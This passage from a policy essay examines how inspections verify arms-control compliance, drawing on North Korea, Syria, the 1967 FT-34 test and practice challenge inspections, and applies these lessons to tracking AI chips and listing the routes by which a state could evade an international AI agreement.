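The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is the heavier isotope plutonium-240. The traces of plutonium left in the waste have the same isotope proportions as the plutonium extracted from the same fuel, so inspectors can tell whether a product sample and a waste sample came from one batch. Another isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at about 5 per cent a year. Because extraction removes the americium already present, the amount in a sample shows how long ago operators extracted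 the plutonium.

In July 1992, inspectors began to find that North Korea's samples did not fit its account. The plutonium did not match the waste, and the analyses suggested several operations instead of the one North Korea had declared. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There had to be undeclared waste from making the declared plutonium, and undeclared plutonium from the operation that produced the declared waste.

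The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, because isotope proportions are the same in a drop as in a full tank. The rest of the waste might have shown which. Blix said that extracting a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the 8 kilograms in a significant quantity would leave about 1,600 cubic metres. The plutonium is far easier to hide, since a few kilograms are no bigger than a fist.

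The inspectors had two likely waste stores to examine, both at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. IAEA officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now concealed. At the other site, North Korea had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. Former inspectors interviewed by PNNL recall recognising this type of store from a waste facility in Iraq, because Russia had supplied both facilities.

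North Korea insisted that the sites were military and objected that the IAEA had used information from another country. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection, the first time it had done so for an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the IAEA board's finding on 1 April that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement.

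The fuel in the reactor was another source of evidence. Measurements of selected rods could have shown how long they had been there, and therefore whether North Korea had removed earlier fuel and extracted its plutonium. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the rods. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that within days the IAEA would lose its chance to select and secure the rods it needed. North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, according to later estimates, but inspectors had lost the best means of checking.

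### Syria's amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all the chemicals it had shipped abroad and all 27 production facilities it had declared. But Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to UN News (2025). A government may amend a declaration to correct an honest mistake, or to admit only what inspectors have already found, so a long series of amendments gives little assurance that the latest version is complete.

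The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 outstanding issues raised since 2014. Inspectors had resolved only seven of them by May 2026. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave the inspectors access. The inspectors had information about more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

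In June 2026, Syria declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites for the newly found material, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Syria's state news agency reports that the government has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

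Even a government that wants to make a complete declaration may be unable to. Syria's new leaders inherited a secret programme without a reliable inventory. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported the site to the OPCW. Danger in the region also forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks in 2026. In May, the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

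### What made the checks possible

Physical traces showed that North Korea's declaration was false, but inspectors needed records to calculate the size of the discrepancy. North Korea did not provide adequate documents, and it then disturbed the reactor fuel that might have provided the same information. South Africa, by contrast, supplied records covering 15 years of production.

Both kinds of evidence depended on cooperation, which depended on each government's motives. South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it. Syria's new government had no reason to protect Assad's secrets, while Assad and the North Korean leadership apparently still had something to hide. The South African case therefore shows that inspectors can reconstruct a programme with the owner's help, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so if the owner were determined to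 cheat, as an evasion scenario assumes.

### A balance for AI chips

The same method could check a country's declaration of its AI chips. Inspectors would add up the chips it had made or imported, subtract those it had exported or scrapped, and compare the result with its declared stock. Nobody has done this for an agreement, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI that amount to a rough version of this calculation for the whole world.

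| Advanced AI chips | Millions |
|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

About 4.5 million chips therefore have no major named owner. Most are probably not hidden, since many belong to smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

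That limit is too reassuring if the cheater is a government. Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is running, and a government could order a well-known company to send some of its chips to a secret site. Epoch AI has located only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 per cent, although it looked only for large facilities.

Small percentage errors are a problem here too. An error of 1 per cent in the world total is about 200,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would be enough for about 20 clusters like the one in the earlier training-run example. Whether one such cluster would matter depends on estimates of how much computing power a covert project needs.

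### Estimates of smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have shown how easily chips can go missing from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many smuggled chips reached China by the end of 2025. Its diversion estimate starts from indictments and news reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its resale estimate multiplies the likely number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might handle.

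| Method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two medians are fairly close, but both rest on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at the highest rate and a million at the lowest. Two cases also account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. The resale method borrows from an earlier model by the American think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, so similar results from the two groups are not independent confirmation.

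One of the two large cases amounts to a material balance for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual transactions instead of estimating a total. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. These transactions are better evidence that smuggling happens than of how much there is, and C4ADS considers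 its figures almost certainly too low.

Customs records offer a further check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could customs offices classifying or recording the same goods differently. Such mismatches are also common in declarations of chemical trade.

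China would also not necessarily hide smuggled chips from an AI agreement. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the government could declare them without admitting a breach of its own law. But an American negotiator would be checking that declaration against an independent estimate whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

### Factories instead of isotopes

Chips leave no isotopes or radioactive waste, so inspectors at an empty building could not tell from such traces how many had run there and would have to rely much more on records. Those records are unusually promising because a few companies make the parts that advanced AI chips need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips and dominates their packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

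Inspectors could check the reported figures for chips and their parts against one another. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, the three memory makers sold 8.4 million stacks for it, and the chip's designer reports making a million chips. That is enough memory for 1.05 million chips. The memory for the other 50,000 might have gone into defective chips, still be in storage, or be in working chips that somebody left out of the report. The factories' scrap records would help inspectors distinguish these cases, as the pilot plant's operating records helped to explain the discrepancy in South Africa.

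Many of these records belong to companies in other countries, so a cheater would find it harder to falsify them than North Korea found it to withhold its own. The main exception is the records of China's own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but even a small share of world output can be a large number of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that no state could now build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search only for those made before the agreement began, and for these they would depend on the makers' sales and shipping records. South Africa happened to keep its records for three times as long as the rules required. Governments that may want an AI agreement later could ask chip and memory makers to preserve their records now.

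## Testing inspections against a team that plays the cheater

Most of the probabilities in an evasion scenario are expert guesses. A field trial can replace some of them with measurements, because the organisers know what they have hidden and can count how much of it the inspectors find. Trials also reveal accidents that nobody would think to write into a scenario, such as a technician saying too much in front of an inspector.

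Inspection exercises differ in how hard anyone tries to cheat. In a rehearsal, inspectors and hosts practise the procedures, and there may be no violations to find. In a measurement trial, the organisers plant a known number of violations and record how many the inspectors catch. In a contest, a team told to cheat chooses its own methods and improves them during the exercise. Most of the best-known exercises were rehearsals, which can show that an inspection is workable but not that it would detect cheating.

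### Real and fake warheads in 1967

The best measurements come from Field Test 34 (FT-34), which the United States ran between June and October 1967. At the time, Washington was offering to move 60 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40, with each side taking the uranium from warheads it destroyed under inspection. The test was the culmination of Project CLOUD GAP, a joint programme of the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to try out possible disarmament measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

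The final report is the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The organisers mixed 40 real bombs and warheads due for retirement with 32 fakes and sent them all through the plants that normally dismantled weapons. The 26 inspectors were military officers who had some experience with nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training. They had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for thinking it fake.

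The planners designed three types of fake to be detectable at successive levels of access. An open door on a dummy bomb showed a bare interior, a gamma-ray detector should have exposed a mock artillery shell, and an X-ray of a modified bomb showed the wrong parts. The planners expected the fourth type, built from a training warhead for the Hawk missile, to fool everyone. After the field work, 15 specialists from weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper, using the information available at each level of access.

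| What inspectors could use | Fakes planners expected them to spot | Fakes spotted in the field | Fakes spotted on paper | Real weapons called real in the field | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the weapon only | 0% | 3% | 8% | 85% | 34 |
| Open access doors, Geiger counter | 25% | 40% | 23% | 90% | 41 |
| Photographs, better radiation detectors | 50% | 53% | 23% | 92% | 60 |
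| X-ray plates | 75% | 62% | 58% | 95% | 112 |

Inspectors who saw only the outside of the weapons were right 48 per cent of the time. Calling every object real would have been right 56 per cent of the time, because 40 of the 72 objects were real. Even when inspectors had X-ray plates, about a quarter of the objects they accepted as real were fake.

The field results also differed from both sets of paper figures. The planners underestimated inspectors with Geiger counters and overestimated inspectors with X-ray plates. The specialists had more expertise than the officers but spotted fewer fakes at three of the four levels. The officers may have benefited from handling the objects and seeing the same types repeatedly.

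Access mattered much more than the size of the team, but more access also exposed more secrets. Some secrets leaked in ways that are hard to foresee. Inspectors worked out the frequency of a bomb's radar fuse by measuring an antenna on its surface, and learned the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that the staff had already cleaned, and analyzing the speck revealed a classified fact.

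The agency calculated that a specially designed building would cut the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one, but inspectors at that level missed nearly every fake. With X-ray plates, the same building would still have exposed 59 secrets. The specialists identified every object correctly only when their paper records included data from complete access to the disassembly, and the agency concluded that reasonable certainty required such access.

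### Cheating in the laboratory

The next step was to analyse the uranium and plutonium from the weapons, and this was the part of FT-34 closest to a contest between inspectors and a cheater. It took place in the plants' own laboratories, where the staff played the cheater. They adjusted instruments by remote control, swapped materials while the inspectors watched, and added an impurity that passed for uranium in one of the tests. In the uranium tests, they aimed to make a sample seem about 2 per cent richer than it was.

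The staff interfered with 187 operations, and the inspectors caught them seven times, or about 4 per cent. Most of these catches were due to the staff's own mistakes. A technician remarked in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed part of an instrument the night before. Another team caught three attempts because a doctored instrument malfunctioned and its output did not match what they could see in the flask. The organisers then repaired the instrument and briefed the technicians better. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 attempts against it.

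The agency considered a 4 per cent chance of being caught on each attempt a substantial risk for a cheater. If attempts were independent, inspectors would have a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 at that rate. The attempts in the test were not independent, because one fault led to three of the seven catches and the staff corrected their mistakes. A real state could make and correct such mistakes before any inspector arrived, so the chance of catching it would probably be lower than calculated.

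The inspectors also attempted a material balance by comparing the weight of the weapons with the weight of what came out of them. The largest discrepancy was 800 pounds, which was about 3 per cent of a batch's weight but 93 per cent of the weight of the fissile material it yielded, so a discrepancy of that size could have concealed the theft of nearly all the fissile material. Unreliable scales and careless arithmetic caused part of the problem. The agency recommended weighing the fissile material separately and analysing it in a laboratory that the inspectors fully controlled.

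*Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a report by the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, says that staff at the Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted the field test would be useful. Although the two countries never carried out the proposed exchange, the test, which took 43 person-years of work, showed that watching a state feed objects into its own plant proves little about what those objects are.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on the same conflict between access and secrecy. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and British officials played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so a mistake could not reveal a real design. The two countries also developed an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from an object but displays only whether it passes an agreed test. Such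 a device could reduce the number of secrets lost at each level of access. FT-34 shows the risk of evasion, because a host that can tamper with the device can fake a pass.

Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017, and France and Germany organised two more in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. All these exercises were mainly cooperative attempts to develop procedures that both sides could accept, so they can't replace FT-34's detection rates, which are almost 60 years old.

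### Practice inspections at chemical and biological sites

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments held practice inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. The bulletin that published Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990) reports that Canada held a trial at a drug factory in Quebec to see how inspectors could follow a listed chemical through the plant and how this would affect business secrets. France tried a challenge inspection at an army ammunition depot that it described as not particularly sensitive. Records of the Conference on Disarmament list an Australian trial at a chemical facility in 1992.

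Britain chose harder sites for its practice inspections. The government told Parliament that it wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security (Hansard, 1990). Cooper, an adviser to the British delegation at the chemical weapons talks, describes six practice challenge inspections. He mentions no hidden chemical weapons for the inspectors to find, so the players were rehearsing how to host an inspection rather than how to evade one.

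In the early inspections, the hosts granted access a little at a time. The inspectors grew frustrated and more suspicious, especially when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty. The hosts responded by inventing random selective access, in which inspectors may enter only a fraction of the rooms or buildings but choose which ones. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, inspectors could choose 20 per cent of the bunkers. At a factory for nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided a sensitive building into about 40 zones and again offered 20 per cent. They covered secret objects in the chosen zones, and the inspectors, one of them a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for.

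Cooper thought that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. This is true only if a violation would take up a lot of space. If inspectors choose eight of 40 zones at random, a cheater using ten zones escapes 8 per cent of the time, but one using a single zone escapes 80 per cent of the time. The technique still gave inspectors far more than a refusal would have, and the convention later listed it among the measures that a host may use under managed access.

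British officials kept practising, and Hansard (1999) mentions another simulated challenge inspection that June. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports the lessons as summarised by John Walker of the British Foreign Office. Inspectors easily missed important clues and became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. Given this and the frustration that Cooper describes, suspicion is a poor guide, because hosts with nothing illegal to hide aroused it both by resisting and by cooperating. Tucker adds that eight countries had run trial challenge inspections, but each trial used only about ten inspectors, and a large military base or chemical complex might need many more.

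Governments also held practice visits at vaccine plants and other biological sites in the 1990s, mainly to see whether visitors could check a declaration without learning commercial secrets. Such visits could help resolve the dispute over trade secrets that contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001. But because the sites had no violations to hide, the visits could not settle Ambassador Mahley's other claim, that inspectors would find nothing useful at a site that did.

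### Searching for a nuclear test in Jordan

Inspectors under the nuclear test ban treaty would have to search a large area for traces of one explosion. The CTBTO first rehearsed a whole inspection in 2008 at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. It held a larger exercise beside the Dead Sea in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014. The Arms Control Association's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14) in Jordan* describes a scenario in which other countries accused a fictional state, Maridia, of testing a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had to find the site or show that the accusation was false.

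Forty inspectors searched about 1,000 square kilometres while other participants played Maridia's officials, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*. Preparations took four years, and the equipment weighed 150 tonnes (CTBTO, 2014). Walker, who had drawn the lessons from the British inspections, led the evaluation. He provisionally concluded that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and clearly improved on the one in Kazakhstan, according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*.

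Those terms mostly concerned whether a large team could deploy its equipment and work under the treaty's rules. The organisers wrote the scenario, and Maridia had no chance to choose its own rock, dig for years or pick a quiet week for its test. One search also cannot measure a detection rate, because inspectors with only an even chance of finding a site would still succeed half the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their chance is at least 90 per cent, they would have to succeed 29 times in a row. Nobody will repeat a five-week exercise 29 times, so the practical way to measure detection is to test single steps many times, as FT-34 did with 720 judgements on weapons.

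### What a role-player cannot reproduce

In the exercises that show what inspectors missed, the host usually controlled what they saw. In FT-34, the host owned the instruments and decided how much of each weapon to show. In Britain, the host set the zone boundaries and covered the objects inside them. Better-trained inspectors would not fix this weakness, since the professional chemists in FT-34 did no better than the officers.

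A real cheater would have further advantages. It could prepare for years with a state's money and intelligence services, whereas the agency called the laboratory's tricks in FT-34 relatively unsophisticated. It could harass the inspectors, which FT-34 deliberately left out. It could also keep undeclared warheads in a bunker and still pass every check in FT-34, because the inspectors examined only what the host brought them.

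Exercises can make cheating look easier than it is. Officials may refuse to take part in a real violation because getting caught could bring down a treaty or end their careers, whereas a technician caught in a trial loses nothing. Practice inspectors also lack the satellite images, intercepted calls and defectors that would direct a real challenge inspection. But exercises can also make cheating look harder. The inspectors in FT-34 were more alert than real ones because they knew that fakes were likely, and inspectors who had seen only honest sites for ten years might miss more. Detection rates from exercises are therefore much more useful for comparing procedures, such as access with and without X-ray plates, than for predicting how often a real state would be caught.

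### An exercise for an AI agreement

No comparable field exercise for an international AI agreement appears to have taken place by early December 2026, although researchers have tested individual verification tools in the laboratory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists future work that includes exercises in which a team tries to defeat the monitoring. In September 2026, Panda and McKeon urged the field to prepare the technical work before a political opportunity appears.

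FT-34 offers a usable design for testing AI inspections. A company could lend a working data centre, and a team separate from its ordinary staff could hide forbidden training runs among legal jobs on randomly chosen days. Inspectors would judge each day's work at several levels of access, and the organisers would record missed violations, false accusations and exposed trade secrets. Violations should be rare, so that the inspectors do not expect one every other day. For part of the trial, the cheating team should also control the measuring instruments, because the inspectors of 1967 did worst under that condition. Computing jobs are far easier to repeat than desert searches, so the trial could include enough attempts to produce a meaningful detection rate.

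A company's engineers would still only be standing in for the foreign government. American and Soviet scientists reduced this problem in 1988, when each side took its instruments to the other's nuclear test site and measured an explosion there. In 1990, their governments signed new rules for checking the size of each other's nuclear tests.

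## A systematic list of routes round an AI agreement

An exercise can test only the evasion routes that its organisers have thought of. The public debate over the INF Treaty in 1988, for example, largely overlooked the route later used for the 9M729 missile. Analysts of AI agreements run the same risk if they just list the forms of cheating that come to mind. It is safer to start from what the agreement forbids and ask how a state could obtain each thing it would need to do it.

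### How the IAEA lists the paths to a bomb

In acquisition path analysis, IAEA analysts set out every technically plausible way for a country to obtain material for a bomb and divide each path into steps (IAEA 2014). For example, a country with a declared uranium processing plant and a declared research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into pieces at a secret workshop, put them in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors then need a way to detect each of the four steps.

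The analysts also estimate how long each path would take, according to *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014). *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer IAEA program that sets a detection target for each step and calculates the least inspection needed to meet it.

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues turned the method into a procedure that a computer can carry out. They draw a network whose points are forms of nuclear material and whose lines are the processes that turn one form into another. A state can move along a line by diverting material from a declared plant, misusing one, importing in secret, or working at a secret site. Analysts delete the lines that a state cannot use. A state without an enrichment plant cannot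 misuse one, but it might still build one in secret. Software then finds every path to weapon material.

To rank the paths, experts grade each process from 0 (attractive to the cheater) to 3 (unattractive) for difficulty, time and cost. The average grade is the length of that line, and the length of a path is the sum of its lines. A path's value to the cheater, d, is the length of the shortest path divided by its own length. The cheater's expected payoff is

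dβ − b(1 − β)

where β is the chance of staying undetected and b is the loss if caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest path has length 2 and another has length 4, so their values are 1 and 0.5, and that b is 1. If the cheater has a 20 per cent chance of staying undetected on the short path and an 80 per cent chance on the long one, the payoffs are −0.6 and +0.2. The harder path is therefore the better choice, which is why the software keeps unattractive paths on the list.

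The list of paths is more trustworthy than their ranking. Listner and colleagues describe estimating the chance of detecting a secret site as an unsolved problem, and one of their suggestions is to use the 90 per cent figure for declared plants. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) found that estimates of how long a path would take are uncertain and open to bias. But the list is complete only if the network is, because software cannot find a path through a process that nobody included.

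*Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) adapted the method to states that already have nuclear weapons. In a 2014 exercise, participants looked for ways to cheat on an imaginary treaty that limited each of two states to 500 deployed warheads. In one path, the cheater raised its deployed total to 660 by loading declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, which required no secret factory or hidden warhead. The participants also found that they could not apply the method properly until someone had defined how large a violation had to be to matter.

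### From uranium to computing power

An AI agreement has the same problem of definition. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit the compute a developer may use to train a model. The strictest limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the loosest is 10<sup>27</sup>. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would exceed the strictest limit in about three days and the loosest in about eight years. A hidden site of that size would therefore be a very serious problem under the strictest limit but a minor one under the loosest.

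The next step is to list what the forbidden result requires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress. Researchers are also an input as long as people do much of the work. A state that obtains a finished model can do without most of these inputs. For each input, an analyst can ask whether a cheater could keep it back, divert it, make it, borrow or steal it, or do without it.

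| Input | Keep back | Divert | Make | Borrow or steal | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Leave old chips out of the declaration | Redirect new chips or misuse declared ones | Build a secret factory | Rent chips in a non-member state | Find methods that need fewer chips |
| Algorithms and data | Hide results from before the agreement | Pass on results of permitted research | Do secret research | Copy another country's work | Use more chips |
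| Researchers | Leave them off the register | Move them from permitted work | Train new ones | Recruit abroad | Let AI systems do the research |
| Finished model | Conceal one made earlier | Copy one from a monitored site | Train one in secret | Steal a foreign one | Not possible, because the model is the goal |

Two questions apply to the whole grid. The first is whether a cheater gathers its chips at one hidden site or spreads them over many small ones. The second is whether the state needs secrecy at all, because it could leave the agreement openly and use everything it already has.

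An analyst can see that a cell in the table is empty, but may not notice that a whole row is missing, and would then overlook every route that depends on it. This is a greater danger for AI than for nuclear safeguards. There are only a few known ways to make weapon material, and they have changed slowly, whereas a new way of building AI might need different hardware or much less of it.

### What the published lists leave out

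Wasil and colleagues published an early list of evasion routes in 2024. They described ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training, each with an example of how a cheater might evade it. A cheater could evade customs records, for example, by making chips domestically or using older ones. Organising the list by detection method helps to find weak points in each method, but it leaves out any route that no method addresses. They say that their search was not systematic, and they leave the use of finished models to later work.

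Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from three goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not running a large training job, and showing that tests of a model are genuine. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because better methods of distributed training will let many separate sites run a single training job. They chose the three goals to illustrate the available tools, so the goals do not cover every possible violation.

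*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the most logical division, adapted from an IAEA framework. A state complies if its declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and it has no undeclared uses. It can therefore break the agreement by misreporting a declared use, declaring a use that is forbidden, running undeclared work in a declared data centre, or running it on hidden chips. Any forbidden use of chips must fall into one of these four classes.

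Baker and colleagues then propose six layers of verification, each of which should cover all four classes. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent, which is doubtful for whistleblowers and interviews because a small, loyal team could defeat both.

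Their scheme is complete only for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It does not cover smaller projects, and states that never join appear only in a list of broader challenges.

Koopmanschap and Barten instead organize their analysis around chips. New chips must reach monitored sites, monitored chips must not be used to break the rules, and inspectors must find existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in the eight proposals into 34 kinds. Fifteen concern monitored sites, 11 concern new chips and only eight concern undeclared chips, although they expect undeclared chips to become the hardest problem as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

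One of the eight is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. According to the comparison, it covers all three problems, with measures such as factory inspections, chip registries and whistleblower protection. The comparison lists no export controls on chips or limits on non-members' use of cloud computing among the report's measures.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips, the response to a violation, and how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Because they count only chips, they omit stolen models and treat research mainly as a clue to where hidden chips might be.

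### Ten routes and the assumptions behind the countermeasures

Combining the published lists with the grid gives ten main routes. Cells of the grid that call for the same countermeasure share a row.

| Route | Input used | Main signature | Main countermeasure | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips withheld at entry | Existing chips | Gap between sales records and the declared stock | Material balance using the makers' records | The records show where chips are as well as who bought them |
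| Diverted new chips | New chips | Chips that leave a factory but never reach a monitored site | Tracking from factory to installation | Each government polices its own companies honestly |
| Secret factory | Home-made chips | Purchases of specialised machines, a large plant | Controls on chip-making equipment | A violation still needs advanced chips |
| One hidden site | Chips from any source above | Heat, cooling equipment, power use | Satellites, power records, informants | The site is large enough to stand out |
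| Many small sites | Chips from any source above | Data traffic between sites | Tracking chips before they disperse | Few chips escaped before tracking began |
| False reports from declared sites | Declared chips | Mismatch between reported work and measurements | Measuring devices and repeat runs of reported work | The host cannot tamper with the instruments |
| Work in a non-member state | Foreign chips | Cloud rentals, payments, travelling staff | Export controls and limits on cloud access | Every state with many chips joins or is cut off |
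| Stolen model | A finished model | Unusual access or data leaving a developer | Strong security, limits on which models chips can run | The thief has too few unmonitored chips to use it |
| Research needing little compute | Algorithms and researchers | Paper trail, unexplained gains in ability | Whistleblowers, intelligence, review of training code | Somebody involved talks |
| Open withdrawal | Everything the state legally holds | Announcement, or expulsion of inspectors | A response prepared in advance | Other states can act before the lead is decisive |

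Some of these routes work only in combination. A covert project that trains its own model needs both a source of chips and a place to run them, so three secret sources and two kinds of hidden site give six combinations. Tracking new chips blocks two of these, and controls on factories block two more as long as a secret plant for advanced chips remains infeasible. The remaining two both begin with a false initial declaration, so checking that declaration deserves the most effort.

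A cheater can also combine several routes, getting a few chips through each. Suppose that 10,000 chips are enough for a significant violation, and that inspectors reliably notice 10,000 chips on any one route but not 4,000. A state that withholds 4,000 old chips, diverts 4,000 new ones and misuses 4,000 declared ones has 12,000, and all of them may go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the detection threshold for each part of the system, for example to half the overall limit. Half would still be too high here, because 4,000 is less than 5,000. With three routes open, the threshold for each has to be about a third of the limit.

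Inspectors can only partly cover three of the ten routes: work in a non-member state, theft of a model, and open withdrawal. A state that never joins does not violate the agreement by building powerful AI, and it may rent its chips to a member that is violating it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on which Scher also worked, gives two examples of threats: countries outside the agreement and covert projects by member states. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only this one restricts non-members' access to cloud computing.

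A party that steals a model does no training, so it can stay below any limit on training compute. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state, so the main constraint is the number of unmonitored chips available to run the model.

A state can withdraw from the agreement openly, and the draft treaty states that its methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The danger resembles that of the spare missiles the Soviet Union could legally store under START. A state with 10,000 H100s in monitored data centres would need 100 days for the training run in the earlier example, so other governments would have 100 days to respond. If it had 100,000 H100s, they would have about ten.

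Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a pause in AI development becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows. Gan's model concerns secret advances, but growing stocks of chips also shorten the warning of an open breakout. In a hypothetical case, two countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the case chosen, but the trend is plausible. It suggests that an agreement that lets members keep adding chips needs a faster response every year.

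### Verifying limits on research

A limit on chips becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a forbidden model to a third, a hidden site with 4,000 chips can do what previously took 12,000. The draft treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips, and Scher's June 2026 paper is about how compliance with the research restrictions could be checked.

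Research projects can be hard to detect because they may need very little computing hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so a covert project aiming for the frontier has to test its ideas at a larger scale. If monitoring covers the large clusters, inspectors can review the training code there for methods that nobody has published or declared. This would make a discovery hard to use, though it would not prevent the discovery itself. The check fails if the project also has a large hidden site, so blocking the research route again depends partly on how well inspectors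 have accounted for chips.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- Eight are aimed at covert projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve are for declared organisations that do similar but permitted work. They include resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, and AI programs that read a company's code and report only possible violations.
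- Five check what declared chips are doing, such as whether a model running on them is helping with forbidden research.
- Three try to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading.

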